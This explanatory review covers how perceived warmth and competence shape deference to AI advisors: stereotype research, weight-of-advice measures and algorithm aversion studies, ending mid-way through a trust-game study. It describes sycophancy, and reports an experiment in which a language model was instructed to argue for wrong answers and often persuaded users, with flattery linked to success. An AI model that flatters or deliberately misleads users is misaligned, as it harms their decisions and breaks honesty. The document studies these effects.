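# How Perceived Warmth and Competence Affect Deference to AI Advisors

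## What warmth, competence and deference mean, and how deference is measured

When people take advice, they judge the advisor as well as the advice. Social psychologists trace much of our impression of another person to two judgements. Perceived warmth is the judgement that someone means well, and perceived competence is the judgement that they can do what they set out to do. Researchers developed these ideas by studying people and social groups, and now also use them to study AI assistants. Either judgement might affect deference, which means moving one's own judgement or decision toward advice because of who or what gives it.

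Suppose a user who plans to repaint a house expects the job to take 40 hours, and asks two AI assistants whether that is realistic. One greets the user, praises the careful planning and agrees that 40 hours sounds about right. The other says only that the job will take 60 hours, because preparing walls takes longer than painting them. Most people would call the first assistant warmer, but the two differ in more than warmth. They differ in manner, meaning how an assistant speaks (its greetings, praise, empathy, emojis or formality), and in stance, meaning what it maintains (whether it agrees with the user, and whether it holds its position under challenge). The curt assistant also sounds certain. If the user follows one of them, we can't tell from this case which difference was responsible. An assistant can be friendly and disagree, or curt and agree, so an experiment on manner has to hold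 stance fixed.

### The stereotype content model

The vocabulary of warmth and competence draws heavily on research on prejudice. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) objected to the older view that prejudice is a uniform dislike of outsiders. They argued that people who meet a stranger want to know what the stranger intends toward them and how effectively the stranger will act on those intentions. Warmth corresponds to intent and competence to capability. Because these are separate questions, people can like a group without respecting it, or the reverse.

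Intent and capability are hard to see, so people infer them from a group's place in society. According to the stereotype content model, they infer competence from status. Groups with prestigious jobs, money and education look able because people assume that position always reflects talent. People infer warmth from competition, so a group seems ill-intentioned if its gains look like their own losses, and nice if it competes with nobody. High or low warmth and high or low competence give four combinations, and the model links each to different emotions.

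| | Low competence (low status) | High competence (high status) |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth (not competitive)** | Pity, sympathy (stereotypes of elderly people) | Pride, admiration (one's own group, close allies) |
| **Low warmth (competitive)** | Contempt, disgust, anger, resentment (stereotypes of welfare recipients) | Envy, jealousy (stereotypes of rich people) |

Fiske and colleagues tested the model on nine samples of Americans. In the first full study, 73 students and 38 other adults used five-point scales to rate how American society sees 23 groups, rather than giving their own opinions. Many groups scored high on either warmth or competence and low on the other. Higher-status groups were seen as more competent, and more competitive groups were seen as less warm.

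The competence scale measured how competent, confident, independent, competitive and intelligent a group seemed, and the warmth scale measured how tolerant, warm, good-natured and sincere it seemed. Because confidence counts toward competence, an AI assistant rated on these scales can score well by sounding sure of itself, without having got anything right. The warmth scale has a similar weakness, since it combines sincerity and good nature into one number.

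The model may also apply to software. *Navigating the Social World* (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers have already extended it to animals and corporations. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people treated computers as social beings, for instance by applying gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. These results concern the user's judgement, and a user can judge that an assistant means well whether or not it has intentions. The model's account of the cues people use to make these judgements is harder to apply, because a chatbot has no salary or diploma. Its users have to rely on other cues, such as its maker's reputation, its past answers and the way it talks.

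### Sounding friendly and meaning well

The friendly assistant's greeting and its praise for the user's planning show its manner, but they are weak evidence that it serves the user's interests. Psychologists have found the same distinction in how we judge people. Leach, Ellemers and Barreto (2007), in *Group virtue*, found that the positive traits people see in their own groups form three distinct factors: morality, sociability and competence. Sociability covers traits such as friendliness and likeability, and morality covers honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness. Researchers had previously called both "warmth". Abele and colleagues, a team of proponents of five competing models seeking common ground, summarize the contrast as one between "deep-level intentions" and "surface-level demeanor".

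Honesty can affect people's impressions of a group more than friendliness does. In *You want to give a good impression?*, Brambilla, Sacchi and colleagues (2012) asked 105 Italian students to imagine an unfamiliar ethnic group, the "Ortandesi", who would soon immigrate to Italy. Each student read that the group was high or low in one quality only, then rated their overall impression from 1 to 7. The average was 5.58 when the group was described as honest, sincere and trustworthy, and 1.94 when it was described as low in those traits. For friendly, warm and likeable, the averages were 4.88 and 3.56. The difference was therefore 3.64 points for honesty and 1.32 for friendliness, which was close to the 1.43 for competence. The students judged an invented group and took no advice, so the result shows what people care about in others but not whose advice they follow.

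Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016), in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, go further and treat morality and sociability as separate dimensions. They asked 507 people in one study and 414 in another to rate individuals they knew, such as someone they liked, disliked or respected. In all ten analyses, the ratings supported three factors rather than the two that a simple split into warmth and competence would predict. They argue that morality indicates what someone is trying to do, competence how likely they are to manage it alone, and sociability how likely they are to win others' help. On this account, friendliness is an asset only in someone with good aims. A charming swindler is worse than a surly one because charm helps him attract victims and allies. Landy and colleagues cite a consistent earlier finding by Peeters that people wanted their friends to be industrious and practical and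 their enemies not to be, but wanted both to be trustworthy.

The distinction between friendliness and goodwill is, if anything, sharper for an AI assistant. Friendliness takes a person some effort and may go along with goodwill. But a developer can add greetings and praise to an assistant with a line of instructions, without changing whether its recommendations favour the user or the company that runs it.

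Users may still confuse an assistant's pleasant tone with good intentions. *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, a 2022 review, covers some studies in which people's impressions of trustworthiness and warmth diverged and others in which they overlapped heavily. It suggests that the two impressions overlap when people have only superficial cues, such as a single photograph, and diverge when people know how someone behaves. By the same reasoning, a user who has exchanged three messages with an assistant may mistake a pleasant tone for good intentions, while a long-term user may not. The literature on AI often uses "warmth" for either one, so it helps to check whether a study varied the assistant's apparent intentions or only its tone.

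Competence also has two facets, which Abele and colleagues call ability (competent, efficient) and assertiveness (assertive, confident). Koch, Smith and colleagues validated a short questionnaire for all four facets of warmth and competence in five studies with 7,972 participants. The curt assistant's flat "60 hours" shows assertiveness, but whether the assistant is able depends on how close that estimate is to the time the painting actually takes.

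### Trust, reliance, persuasion and choice of advisor

Trust, reliance, persuasion and choice of advisor are different things, but writers on AI often cite studies of them as if they measured the same thing. Several apparent contradictions in this field come from mixing them up.

Trust is an attitude. Li and colleagues report that researchers on human relationships usually define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another's actions, while researchers on automation describe it as an attitude that guides how much people depend on a system. Both groups often measure it with questionnaires. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on AI advisors, follows a standard account on which trust comes from perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. On that account, a trust score already combines perceived competence with perceived good intentions, so if a study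 finds that both correlate with trust, the correlations come partly from the questionnaire itself.

Reliance means acting on advice, whatever one says about trusting its source. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence on how well reliance matches stated trust. Some researchers have found a strong relationship. Others have found that people's opinion of a decision aid diverged from their use of it, and one team found the mismatch large enough to name it the "trust reliance paradox". Love and colleagues consider behaviour more important. In their example of a radiographer with an AI aid, the patient's treatment depends on the radiographer's diagnosis, and hardly at all on how the radiographer would rate the aid afterwards.

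Persuasion depends on what the message contains. If the user thinks over the curt assistant's remark about preparing walls, finds it correct and changes an estimate, the user has been persuaded, and the same remark from a neighbour would have had the same effect. Deference is the part of the change that depends on the source. To isolate it, an experimenter keeps the message constant and varies only the apparent advisor. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) did this with more than 1,100 crowdworkers in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*. Everyone received advice from the same pool, with the same stated accuracy of 80%, but half saw it with an icon of a person and half with an icon of a computer.

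Choosing an advisor comes before all of these. *Advice from artificial intelligence* distinguishes seeking advice from using it, because a person can do one without the other. A user may return to the friendly assistant every day because the conversations are pleasant, but still discount its estimates. Another may dislike the curt assistant and consult it only twice a year, but do whatever it recommends. Popularity and preference are therefore poor measures of deference by themselves.

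### The judge-advisor experiment

Most measurements of deference come from the judge-advisor system, an experimental design that the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley introduced. A participant, the "judge", makes an estimate, such as the distance between two cities or the year the Suez Canal opened. The participant then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final answer. Some experimenters pay participants for accuracy. The advice is usually just a number, so the advisor has almost no chance to persuade the participant by argument.

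From the three numbers researchers compute the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the user who began at 40 hours hears 60 from the curt assistant and settles on 55, the weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75. Staying at 40 would give 0, moving halfway, to 50, would give 0.5, and moving to 60 would give 1.

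The formula can give weights below 0 or above 1. A user who reacts against the advice and drops to 35 gets a weight of −0.25. One who started at 59 and ended at 62 gets 3, because the advice was only one hour from the first estimate, even though the user moved just three hours. Researchers clip such values, usually to a maximum size of 1, but Vodrahalli and colleagues allowed up to 5 to include people who became more confident than the advice.

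A worse problem is that the standard measure of deference is undefined when the advisor agrees with the user. The friendly assistant's advice equals the user's first estimate of 40 hours, so the denominator of the weight is zero. To study how agreement affects deference, an experimenter has to let the assistant agree on some questions and then measure the weight on others where it differs from the user, or measure something else, such as how confident the user becomes.

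A mean weight on advice can also hide how people use it. Love and colleagues point out that studies typically report a mean of about 0.3. That mean could come from people who always move part of the way toward the advice, or from people who ignore it 70% of the time and adopt it fully the other 30%. When Soll and Larrick plotted individual weights in an earlier study, they found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. Love and colleagues gave 89 people a long series of identical tasks, judging the mix of blue and orange dots in a display with a machine's recommendation available, and found that simple averaging described most participants best. Vodrahalli and colleagues treat whether people change their answer and how far they change it as separate decisions. In their data, the label "AI" or "human" affected whether people changed their answer but made little difference to how far they moved once they did.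 Warmth or competence could likewise affect either decision, and a mean would not show which.

What people know about an advisor affects how much weight they give the advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. The descriptions mostly concerned expertise. In the usual set-up, described in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, the advisor is absent and unknown to the judge, so most of this research could not detect an effect of friendliness.

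Many decisions, such as whether a mole is benign or malignant, can't be answered on a scale. For these, researchers use the switch rate, which is the share of people's initial disagreements with the advice that end with them changing to the advised answer. This measure is coarser because it misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer. For example, someone whose confidence in their first answer falls from 95% to 55% has not switched. Love and colleagues criticise yes-or-no measures for this reason.

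The switch rate also needs splitting by whether the advice was right. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify 24 skin lesions each, before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. In 1,384 cases the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the doctor switched to the right answer in 139 of them, or 10%. In another 569 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor switched to a wrong answer in 82 of them, or 14%. The overall switch rate of 11% suggests that the doctors rarely deferred to the AI, but it hides the fact that they deferred slightly more often when the AI was wrong. The 139 gains minus the 82 losses leave 57 more correct answers out of 5,352, or about 1%, which is the improvement that Küper and colleagues report.

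### How much deference is due

Whether a weight of 0.75 is high or low depends on how good the advice is. For numerical estimates, a short derivation gives a benchmark.

Suppose the user's estimates and the assistant's are both unbiased, meaning that they err upward as much as downward, and that their errors are independent of each other. Measure the typical size of each one's errors by its variance, the average squared error. If the user puts weight w on the advice and 1 − w on the first estimate, the final answer has the variance

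(1 − w)² × own variance + w² × advisor's variance

The first term shrinks as w grows and the second term rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight at which the total is smallest:

best weight on advice = own variance / (own variance + advisor's variance)

When the user and the assistant are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, which Bailey and colleagues give as the rational use of independent, well-intentioned advice. Suppose instead that the user's estimates of painting time have an error spread (a standard deviation) of 20 hours and the assistant's have a spread of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight is 400/500 = 0.8. The best final estimate is then 56 hours, and the user who chose 55 was only one hour off. A weight of 0.8 reduces the error spread of the final answer to about 9 hours, which is lower than either party's alone. The usual weight of 0.3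 would leave it at about 14. Deference is undue when the user gives the advice more weight than the advisor's accuracy warrants, which in this example means a weight above 0.8.

The benchmark also accounts for each of the judgements about an advisor. Perceived competence amounts to the user's estimate of the advisor's variance, so a user who thinks an assistant is more accurate is right to give it more weight. Perceived good intentions correspond to the assumption that the advice is unbiased. If the user suspects that the assistant's answers are biased by 20 hours but can't tell in which direction, the square of that bias is added to the advisor's variance in the formula, and the best weight falls from 0.8 to 400/900, or 0.44. A greeting changes neither variance and adds no bias, so it should not change the weight unless the user has some reason to think that friendly assistants are more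 or less accurate than curt ones.

Real users have to estimate these variances, and often do so badly. The benchmark is still useful in experiments because the experimenter knows the variances, or can at least hold them constant while changing the assistant's tone. Any change in the weight must then come from the tone.

Two further terms describe how people treat machines as a class. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Vodrahalli and colleagues observe that findings so far vary with the setting. Both terms describe the weight given to an algorithm relative to a person, not relative to the benchmark. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and an equally accurate person's advice a weight of 0.3 shows algorithm appreciation, but if the due weight is 0.8, they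 still give both far too little.

Sycophancy is a property of the advisor. It means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user more than the facts support. Flattery is part of the advisor's manner, while unwarranted agreement is part of its stance. Only unwarranted agreement affects the benchmark, because an assistant that shifts its answer toward the user's figure of 40 hours no longer makes errors independent of the user's.

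## The view that perceived competence decides whether advice is followed

Most people who ask how long a paint job will take want an accurate estimate. If so, they should judge an advisor by how often it is right, and give its advice more weight the more competent they believe it to be. On this view, warmth makes an assistant pleasant, so people like it and come back to it, but it doesn't affect how much weight they give its advice.

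### Why belief in ability should set the weight

For numerical estimates, the best weight on advice depends on the error variances of the user and the advisor. Choices between two answers follow an even simpler rule. Suppose a user prefers one answer and has probability p of being right. The assistant prefers the other answer and has probability a of being right. If their errors are independent, a disagreement can arise in two ways. Either the user is right and the assistant wrong, with probability p(1 − a), or the assistant is right and the user wrong, with probability a(1 − p). Switching pays when

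a(1 − p) > p(1 − a), which simplifies to a > p

So users should switch whenever they think the assistant is more likely to be right than they are. Suppose someone is 60% sure of their answer and thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time. The chance that only the assistant is right is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the user is right is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If exactly one of them is right, switching gives the user a 73% chance of being right (0.32/0.44). As with numerical estimates, the assistant's friendliness doesn't affect the calculation, which assumes its goodwill.

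The rule predicts that people will defer more if they think the assistant is competent, and less if they think they are competent themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found both patterns. In early 2024 they asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered them a ready-made GPT-4 plan for each. Participants asked to see the AI's plan for 81% of the events. Those with more confidence in the AI beforehand asked more often, and their final plans resembled its text more closely. Those with more confidence in their own planning asked less often and borrowed less. These are correlations, so a general enthusiasm for technology could explain part of them. In the skin-lesion experiment, Küper and colleagues likewise found that more experienced dermatologists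 relied less on the AI.

According to *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people are more likely to seek advice from humans and AI systems they perceive as competent, though what counts as competence depends on the task. In one experiment the review describes, people preferred a human advisor for identifying the emotion in a photograph and an AI for addition and subtraction. The review also cites a study in which more agreeable chatbots attracted more users. This fits the competence view, which expects friendliness to affect whom people choose to talk to rather than whether they follow the advice.

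### Why people abandon some algorithms and prefer others

The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion seem at first to show people ignoring ability. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants saw an algorithm make forecasts, a human make forecasts, both, or neither. In some studies, the task was to predict MBA students' performance from their application data. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had just watched it beat the human.

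The participants' confidence in the algorithm had also fallen, however. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. So the participants may well have acted on their beliefs about ability, but they judged the algorithm's errors more harshly than the human's when forming those beliefs.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported a seemingly opposite result. In one experiment, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate to help them revise the guess. Everyone received the same estimate, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. The preference for the algorithm also appeared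 in forecasts of songs' popularity and of romantic attraction. It weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Beliefs about ability can explain both sets of results. Logg's participants had seen no mistakes, so they could keep assuming that algorithms are good at estimates, while many of Dietvorst's had seen one make errors. The professionals presumably rated their own forecasting highly, which raises p in the rule above and makes the algorithm's advice look less useful. The two teams also measured different things. Dietvorst's participants made an all-or-nothing choice about whose forecasts would determine their pay, and someone who rejects an algorithm in that choice might still move an estimate a third of the way toward its advice.

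A third study from the same period, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019), examined the beliefs directly in four online experiments on more than 1,400 people and two field studies on more than 56,000. People trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for tasks that seemed objective, which Castelo and colleagues attributed to a belief that algorithms lack the abilities subjective tasks require. Presenting a task as more objective increased trust and use. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the task stayed the same and only people's view of it changed. But the distinction between objective and subjective tasks doesn't explain everything. Predicting whether two people will be attracted to each other seems highly subjective, and Logg's participants still gave the algorithm more weight.

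All three papers predate today's chat assistants. Their algorithms mostly produced a number or a recommendation, with no conversation and little personality, so the papers isolate the effect of perceived competence fairly well but barely test the effect of warmth.

### What the meta-analyses add

The most relevant meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), combined 442 comparisons of AI with humans from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Qin and colleagues measured preference with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, with positive values meaning that people favoured AI. They proposed that people favour AI when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. The average d was 0.27 in contexts that met both conditions and −0.50 in the others.

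The paper's supplement gives more detail on capability. In one analysis, Qin and colleagues split the contexts at the median on each of the two ratings and calculated the average preference in each group.

| | Little need for personalization | High need for personalization |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Where personalization matters little, the contexts in which AI seems capable score 0.90 higher than those in which it doesn't, a large difference that fits the competence view. Where personalization matters a lot, as in therapy or job interviews, the difference is 0.04, so perceived capability apparently has almost no effect.

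A defender of the competence view could answer that personalization is a kind of competence. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the paper, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people feel AI "can't grasp their personal situations", which is a doubt about ability. That may be right, but the view becomes hard to refute if every reason for preferring a human can be redescribed as a doubt about some ability. A patient who wants a doctor to see them as an individual may be hoping for a better diagnosis, or may want somebody who cares what happens to them.

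The data can't settle whether perceived competence decides if people follow advice, partly because the participants did not make the ratings. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task called for personalization. The pattern therefore comes from comparing contexts that differ in many other ways. Results also varied widely within each group of contexts. In the group most favourable to AI, the 80% prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.26 to 0.66, so aversion would not be surprising even there.

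Qin and colleagues also had thirteen coders rate how analytical and how emotional each of 93 decision contexts was. The two ratings together did not predict where people would favour AI, and neither did either rating combined with capability or personalization. This counts against any simple rule that people want machines for logic and humans for feelings, and against the idea that capability is enough by itself. Appreciation of AI was stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, in countries with low unemployment, and when researchers measured attitudes rather than behaviour. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

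Other pooled estimates are broadly compatible. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). They argue that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often reflects how researchers study it. An average over two decades of experiments is therefore a poor guide to how someone will treat a chat assistant today.

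On the competence view, people can also dislike an advisor and still use it, and some marketing research supports this. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 results from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers tended to perceive these agents less favourably than human staff, but chose and bought from them about equally. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that scepticism about automated agents matters little to a business, because customers value the agents' performance. But price or convenience, rather than perceived competence, could also explain the similar sales. Qin and colleagues found the opposite gap, with people more favourable to AI in what they reported than in what they did, so it seems safest not to treat attitudes and behaviour as substitutes for each other.

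*Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examines whether people need to see an automated agent as humanlike before they see it as warm or competent. Across 1,191 results, the three perceptions seemed to form in parallel, which would mean an assistant can seem competent without seeming human. For tasks that threaten a customer's self-esteem, such as private tutoring, people did not see automated agents as less competent than humans. The analysis covers customers' intentions but not their behavior, so it can't show which perception they act on.

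### Cold but competent sources

Comparisons between humans and AI change several things at once. Research on persuasion between people can compare warmth and competence more directly, because some groups have a reputation for one and not the other. Linne, Schäfer and Bohner (2022), in *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, showed 92 people, most of them students, a review of a shower foam that was supposedly based on comments from 153 members of a single group. Some participants read that the reviewers were lawyers or career women, whom people stereotype as competent but cold. Others read that they were housewives or disabled people, stereotyped as warm but less competent. Another set of participants read that the reviewers were students.

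The text of the review was the same in every condition. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how likely they were to buy or recommend the foam, participants averaged 3.49 when the reviewers were competent but cold and 2.45 when they were warm but less competent (d = 0.73). Student reviewers, whom participants saw as both warm and fairly competent, scored 3.40, so adding warmth to competence did not raise the ratings. After Linne and colleagues accounted for what participants thought of the arguments, higher ratings of the reviewers' warmth went with slightly lower ratings of the foam.

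The researchers suspected that the experiment itself had made people want to be accurate, and tested this on another 203 participants. Before reading the review, some imagined crossing a course of ropes without touching any, which was meant to make them care about precision. Others imagined crossing it hand in hand with teammates, which was meant to make them care about connection. The competent but cold groups were then more persuasive in the precision condition, and the warm groups were more persuasive in the connection condition.

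This result is fragile, because the interaction had a p-value of 0.046, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. When participants rated individual features of the foam, the warm groups scored slightly higher overall, regardless of what people had imagined beforehand. Still, it is plausible that motives matter, which would limit the competence view. Someone planning a paint job presumably wants accuracy, while someone who opens a chat assistant for company may want something else and take advice differently.

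### When perceived competence comes loose from accuracy

In a pilot study about a shower foam, people credited housewives with the most relevant expertise, yet lawyers and career women were more persuasive. Participants seem to have responded to a general impression of ability rather than to knowledge of the product. If perceived competence works this way, following advisors who seem competent may not make people more accurate.

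A similar problem appears in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, in which they secretly removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. People who declined the advice included the missing step in 30% of their plans, compared with only 15% for people who asked for advice. Confidence in the AI was unrelated to whether someone caught the omission. In a second study, they randomly assigned 300 participants to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. The advice did make plans more complete overall, so people had some reason to be more confident. But they became more confident without checking the output well enough to notice the missing step.

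An assistant that keeps getting things wrong is the hardest test for this view. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an assistant's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and gave their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. Over the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means participants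 saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback? | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
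| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students discussed a last question on which they had little confidence. The assistant's record clearly mattered, but even an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four persuaded 61% of the students who used it. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the second experiment, which repeated this with 128 students and no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

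The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, so the earlier contrast cannot be explained by running the experiments at different times. The assistant's record again affected persuasion only when students got feedback. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant was slightly more persuasive, at 48% to 38%, though that gap could easily be due to chance.

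For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and had some of them play the advisor. Everyone received feedback. Nobody learned in advance whether the advisor was a person or an AI, although 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the humans, who barely benefited. This partly matches what Dietvorst and colleagues found, since people penalized the AI more than the humans for mistakes. But an AI that had been wrong half the time still persuaded slightly more people than a human who had always been right.

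Participants' trust in the AI seems to have started high. In the fourth experiment, they sided with it in 83% of the disagreements in first conversations, before it had any track record. Feedback then gave them reasons to lower their trust, which mostly stayed the same without feedback. Outside a laboratory, few people get the correct answer from an authoritative source five minutes after asking for advice. However, the participants had less at stake than many real users. They earned nothing extra for being right, and all five conversations took place in one sitting.

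### Do people still follow the competence they perceive?

A defender of the competence view can accept all of this, because the view is about perceived competence, and people who can't discover an assistant's errors will keep seeing it as competent. On this reading, the students without feedback deferred because they still thought the assistant was competent, while feedback changed the other students' beliefs and then their behaviour. The one-line hints support this reading. They gave only an answer, without argument or charm, and their record still changed how many people followed them, from 25% for a hint that had always been right to 6% for one that had always been wrong.

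The reply is good but incomplete, because some students noticed the errors and deferred anyway. In the second experiment, students rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the others, by 3.0 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, yet followed all three about equally. In the first, they rated the consistently wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, though most had just taken its advice. That is hard to justify under the rule derived earlier. The students estimated their own chance of being right at about 60%, and an advisor that has been wrong four times out of four should fall well below that. However, they gave the ratings at the very end, so their opinion of the assistant may have dropped only after the last round of feedback.

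A simpler explanation is that the assistant argued well. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of people, while hints alone persuaded 17%. In the fourth, the AI wrote messages about four times as long as the humans' and used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% of the humans'. Much of its success probably came from persuasion rather than deference. But a fluent argument, like confident wording, can also make an advisor seem competent, so persuasion and deference are difficult to separate in a conversation.

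One result fits the competence view less well. Jones and colleagues coded the conversations for 14 features, and flattery was the persuasive strategy most strongly linked to success. The odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times higher when the assistant flattered the participant in its opening message. The study did not assign flattery at random, so flattery may not have caused the difference. It was also not essential. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the earlier GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

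The participants were also bad at working out why an assistant was wrong. It had been instructed to mislead them and could otherwise have answered correctly. Yet those who used the consistently wrong assistant in the first experiment rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The difference matters because an assistant that is only weak at physics may still be worth consulting about history, while one that is trying to mislead its user is no safer on a subject it knows well.

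## The view that perceived good intentions come first

On this view, people judge whether an advisor means well before they care about its ability, much as in the stereotype content model. Ability is only good news if the advisor is on our side, because an advisor who wants to mislead people does more harm the more they know. A dishonest salesman who understands fund fees can pick the worst fund on the list and make it sound sensible, while one who doesn't may recommend a good fund by accident. If the view is right, people should trust a capable machine with its own agenda least of all.

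### When ability counts against an advisor

The competence view's rule, to switch whenever the assistant is more likely to be right, assumes goodwill. To drop the assumption, suppose the user thinks the assistant means well with probability g. If it means well, it recommends the answer it believes correct, and if it doesn't, it recommends the other one. It judges correctly with probability a, which is above one half. A well-meaning assistant's advice is then right with probability a and a hostile one's with probability 1 − a, so

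chance that the advice is right = ga + (1 − g)(1 − a) = ½ + (2g − 1)(a − ½)

If the user thinks the assistant is more likely than not to have goodwill, the second term is positive and a more able assistant gives better advice. If the user thinks goodwill is less likely than that, the term is negative and greater ability makes the advice worse. At g = ½, the advice is as likely to be good as bad, regardless of the assistant's ability.

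The earlier user is 60% sure of an answer, and the assistant judges correctly 80% of the time. Switching to the assistant's answer now improves the user's odds only if the user thinks the chance of goodwill is above two-thirds. If the user puts it at 20%, the advice has a 32% chance of being right. With an assistant that judges correctly 95% of the time, that chance falls to 23%.

The formula describes the extreme case, in which the advisor's goal is for the client to be wrong. Few real advisors have that goal, and the argument weakens as the advisor's interests overlap more with the client's. A bank's chatbot, for example, is meant to make sales, but on most questions its recommendation may suit the customer as well as the bank.

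There is some evidence that people judge machines along these lines. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, report nine studies with 3,300 participants. People rated an AI system as warmer when they thought its interests matched their own, and as more competent when they thought it acted on its own initiative. A machine that freely pursues its own goals should therefore seem competent but cold. *Beyond the Machine* (Curșeu and Radu, 2026) presents a theory, centered on autonomy, of how people respond to humanlike AI. It proposes that humanlike features encourage trust in systems that assist people but can provoke suspicion of systems that decide for themselves. The paper reports no new data to test this theory.

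### A trust game with human and AI partners

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, tested judgements of warmth and competence against each other. They recruited 400 US residents, representative in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, to play one round of the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. The participant and another player each start with 10 tokens. The participant sends the other player any number of them, the experimenters triple that number, and the other player decides how many to send back. A participant who sends all 10 could finish with as many as 40 or with none. Each token was worth a penny, paid on top of a base payment of 45p.

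Before deciding, participants read a three-sentence description of the other player. The player was described as a human or an AI agent, as a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them", and as having a skill level of 1/10 or 10/10 in the game. Samson and Zaleskiewicz randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight combinations. They predicted that warmth would matter more for human players and competence more for AI players.

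The prediction about AI was wrong. Participants sent well-disposed players 6.31 tokens on average and ill-disposed ones 4.16, a difference of 2.15. Skill made a difference of only 0.67, with 5.56 tokens for skilled players and 4.89 for unskilled ones. Partial eta squared was 0.10 for warmth and 0.01 for competence. This is the share of the variation in tokens that a factor accounts for after setting aside the effects of the others.

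| | Human player | AI player |
|---|---|---|
| **Well disposed** | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| **Ill disposed** | 4.85 | 3.47 |

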